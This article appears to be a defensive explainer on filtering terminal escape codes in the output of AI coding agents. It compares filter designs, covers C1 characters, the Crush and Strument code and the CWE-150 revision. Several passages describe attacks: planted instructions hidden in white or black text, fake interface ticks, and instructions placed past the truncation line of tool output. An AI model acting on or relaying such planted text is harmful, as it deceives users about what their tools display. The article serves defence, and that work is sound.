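Rehberger advised developers to encode control characters by default and offer raw output as an option where a tool needs it. His own dillma.py did the reverse because he wrote it to demonstrate the attack.

The default matters because a user who asks for a summary of a file usually has no reason to suspect the file, and so no reason to turn protection on. A user who wants the model to draw coloured text can ask for raw output. Encoding output unnecessarily is also less harmful than printing it raw unnecessarily, since stray punctuation on the screen is a smaller problem than a stranger's text controlling the terminal.

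Encoding control characters rarely inconveniences programmers, because a script that prints in colour normally contains the escaped code `\x1b[31m`, which the filter leaves unchanged.

The filter has to run after the tool has decoded the provider's JSON reply, because the raw ESC character appears only then. MITRE's general rule, in its catalogue entry CWE-150, is that programs should decode input before checking it and not decode it again afterwards.

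### Four kinds of filter

Encoding control characters instead of removing them lets developers investigate how the characters got there. laanwj (2019), in *util*, chose encoding for this reason when proposing a filter for Bitcoin Core's log messages. The filter used the notation of the C programming language, in which ESC is `\x1b`. Caret notation has a small advantage over C's, because `printf` and similar programs would turn `\x1b` back into a raw ESC but leave `^[` alone.

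Deleting escape codes gives cleaner text. The filter in ftui_render's *sanitize.rs*, part of a software library for terminal interfaces, removes each code whole, so the user sees only "Error". It has to find where each code ends, but an attacker can leave a code unfinished. The filter therefore stops deleting at a line break, because otherwise one unfinished code could make it delete the rest of a log.

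Deleting escape codes can also mislead users. MITRE lists a flaw in an application that asked for permission to open a file but removed the escape codes from the file name it displayed. The real name still contained them, so the user could approve access to a different file from the one shown. Caret notation would have made the codes visible, so encoding is the better choice for approval prompts.

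Tools can also allow only chosen characters and reject everything else. Rehberger suggested this as well, and MITRE recommends allowing printable characters and selected whitespace in model output, with the advice "Be deliberate about what to allow." Even whitespace needs care, because the carriage return, one of MITRE's examples of acceptable whitespace, moves the cursor to the start of the line, where later text can cover what the user was about to read.

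Some developers want to allow colour codes too, because these codes can't move the cursor or access the clipboard. The coding agent described in *atomcode-tuix* on docs.rs allows them only in text that the program writes itself. Its documentation warns that a model's answer could hide a sentence in black letters on a black background, or imitate the program's own interface by putting a green tick next to a false statement. A filter that allowed colour codes would also have let through the white text in the Trail of Bits test of Claude Code.

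The simplest method is to replace only the ESC byte with a placeholder. Trail of Bits suggested this, reasoning that every escape code modern terminals recognise begins with ESC. It takes one line of code and stops every escape code that begins with ESC, but it doesn't stop backspaces, which can cover text without that byte.

| Method | Red "Error" on the screen | C1 control characters | Main drawback |
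|---|---|---|---|
| Encode control characters | `^[[31mError^[[0m` | Blocked if the filter includes them | Clutters the text |
| Delete whole codes | `Error` | Blocked if the filter includes them | Hides evidence of tampering |
| Allow only printable characters | `[31mError[0m` | Blocked | Needs a definition of "printable" for every language |
| Replace ESC alone, here with `?` | `?[31mError?[0m` | Not blocked | Misses codes that don't use ESC |

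### Control characters beyond ESC

ASCII stops at number 127. Later standards added 32 more control characters, U+0080 to U+009F in Unicode. Programmers call these C1 and the original set C0. Several C1 characters are short forms of two-character codes. For example, U+009B means the same as ESC followed by an opening bracket, and U+009D means the same as ESC followed by a closing bracket.

A filter that replaces only the ESC byte, 1B in hexadecimal, misses control sequences that start with U+009B instead. For example, if a model writes U+009B followed by `31m`, a terminal that accepts C1 characters turns the following text red. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores U+009B as the bytes C2 and 9B, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

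BASHing data 2 (2025), a blog about working with text data, reported that every terminal emulator its author had looked at acted on C1 characters, though the author hadn't tried every emulator. One of these characters started a new line in the terminal but not in a text editor. This shows that some terminals act on characters that an ESC-only filter lets through, though not that each of those terminals accepts every C1 character.

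A filter that removed C1 characters by deleting the byte 9B wherever it appeared would damage Russian text, because UTF-8 stores the Cyrillic letter Л as D0 9B. ftui_render avoids this by removing a byte from 80 to 9F only as part of a pair that begins with C2. C1 characters can also appear by accident. BASHing data 2 mostly finds them where a program has converted text from one encoding to another incorrectly. Anyone repairing such a file needs to know which characters were there, which is another reason to encode them instead of deleting them.

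### Cleaning text before adding colour

Coding agents use a lot of colour in their output, such as red for removed lines of code and green for added ones. Escape codes produce these colours. A filter applied just before the text reaches the terminal can't distinguish the agent's codes from an attacker's, so it would remove both. If the developer set the filter to allow the agent's colours, an attacker could use the same colours.

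Strument, a terminal coding tool, cleans untrusted text as it enters the part of the program that handles output, and only then adds colours, according to its *render* documentation (2026). It treats any text that a model can influence as untrusted: the model's answer, the file names it passes to tools, the changes it proposes and the output of the commands it runs.

Programmers forget to call filters, so some libraries mark trusted text in the data itself. *terminal_escape* marks text that the program has styled and automatically cleans any ordinary string joined to it. If a programmer forgets to mark styled text, the output loses some colour but the user stays protected.

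The same treatment has to cover every route to the screen. When Strument's developers examined its actual output, they found that quotation marks did nothing to an escape code inside a file name, while the code that formats the model's answer happened to break up some escape codes because it treats an opening bracket as the start of a link. From a review of the code, they had expected the answer to reach the terminal unfiltered and the quotation marks to make file names safe. According to the documentation, "Inconsistent filtering is harder to reason about than none." Strument now has a test that sends an escape code through every public entry point of its output and fails if one survives. A similar test might have spared GitHub CLI's users the three months between its two fixes.

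A model's reply usually reaches the tool a few characters at a time, so an escape code may be split, with ESC in one piece and `[31m` in the next. This doesn't affect a filter that encodes one character at a time, but a filter that deletes whole codes must keep track of an unfinished code between pieces, or it will remove the ESC and print the leftover `[31m`.

### Crush adds a filter and removes it

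The coding agent Crush shows that even a short filter can be hard to fit into a working program. Bagabas wrote one so that the results of tool calls would display without unintended formatting. It spelled out control characters in faint type. Kujtim Hoxha accepted the work, which included six test cases, in *Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences* and then undid it in *Merge pull request #192 from charmbracelet/revert-176-escape-sequences*. The *Commit log* of Charmbracelet, the company behind Crush, lists only one other merged pull request in between.

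Hoxha gave no reason for the reversal in either the change or the log. The original pull request had also changed how Crush reads lines from files, and the reversal undid that too, so the filter may not have been the problem.

Bagabas wrote a second version, *fix(tui): escape control characters in tool call content*, which replaces each C0 control character and DEL (number 127) with a small picture of its name, such as ␛ for ESC. It does not cover C1 characters. The second version turns tabs in code into spaces before filtering, whereas the first would have printed `\t` at the start of every line indented with tabs. The first version also added faint styling before Crush coloured the code, which mixed escape codes into the colouring program's input. The second adds only ordinary characters at that stage.

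Tabs have caused problems in other agents too. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses *oai-codex-ansi-escape* (2025) to convert text containing escape codes into lines it can draw. The converter needed a fix in October 2025 because tabs made the display glitchy when users scrolled.

Crush's developers have since rewritten its interface. In Charmbracelet's *tools.go*, the functions that display plain text, code and formatted tool output no longer call Bagabas's filter. They pass the text through other parts of the program that may clean it, so a test like Strument's would be needed to show whether raw codes reach the terminal.

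### The 2026 revision of CWE-150

CWE-150 has existed since 2006. In August 2025, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, who co-wrote garak, suggested that it should cover language models, and MITRE published the revision on 30 April 2026. The revision cites Derczynski's and Rehberger's posts. Its example differs slightly from theirs because the attacker plants material in the model's training data instead of in a file the model reads later. The same filter works in both cases because it checks only the model's output.

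MITRE rates two defences and gives one of them, filtering, a "High" rating for effectiveness, because text restricted to printable characters can't contain an escape code. This is true regardless of how the attacker manipulated the model or which model the tool uses. A developer can add the filter without help from the model's maker.

The other defence is to keep escape codes out of the model's vocabulary, which garak's vocabulary probe inspects. The model's maker can remove the codes from the text used to build the vocabulary, or remove their tokens after it is built. MITRE thinks this is unlikely to make answers worse, even answers about terminal colours. That seems right, since such answers normally write the codes in escaped form.

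MITRE rates this defence "Limited" because a model may still assemble a code from several tokens. Many vocabularies include a token for every byte so that the model can write any text. If the maker removes a token for the complete red code, the model can still write ESC, then `[`, then `31m`. Removing ESC itself would prevent that, but the model could still write `\x1b[31m` in ordinary characters, and a code-execution tool could decode it. Changing the vocabulary also has no effect on text that an agent displays straight from a log or an MCP server, because the model never writes that text.

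Both ratings are MITRE's judgements, and the entry includes no measurements to support them. The reasoning is still sound, provided the filter covers every path and the developer chooses the permitted whitespace carefully.

### What terminals and shared libraries can do

Terminal makers can protect people whose tools have no filter. Some terminals already require confirmation before opening a link or remove the final newline from pasted text. Terminal makers could also require permission for clipboard writes and ignore C1 characters unless a user turns them on. These changes limit the worst outcomes but can't prevent a false display, because a terminal can't distinguish a request to move the cursor that came from the tool's developer from one that came from a stranger's file.

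Shared libraries could give developers of new agents a tested filter even if they don't know about escape codes. Trail of Bits called for standard filters in the software kits that developers use to build MCP applications, and for explicit guidance on applications that run in a terminal. Until those exist, it advises users to check an MCP tool's code and descriptions in an editor, where suspicious characters show up.

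### Planted instructions still reach the model

A filter changes what the terminal does with text, but a model can follow planted instructions that contain no escape codes. If Claude Code had filtered its output in the Trail of Bits test, the sentence about the download server would have appeared on the screen in ordinary type, and the user could have noticed it. The model would still have read the sentence and could still have recommended the server.

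That chance depends on what else the interface hides. For example, Charmbracelet's code for Crush shows only the first ten lines of a tool's output unless the user expands it. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction on the eleventh line without using an escape code.
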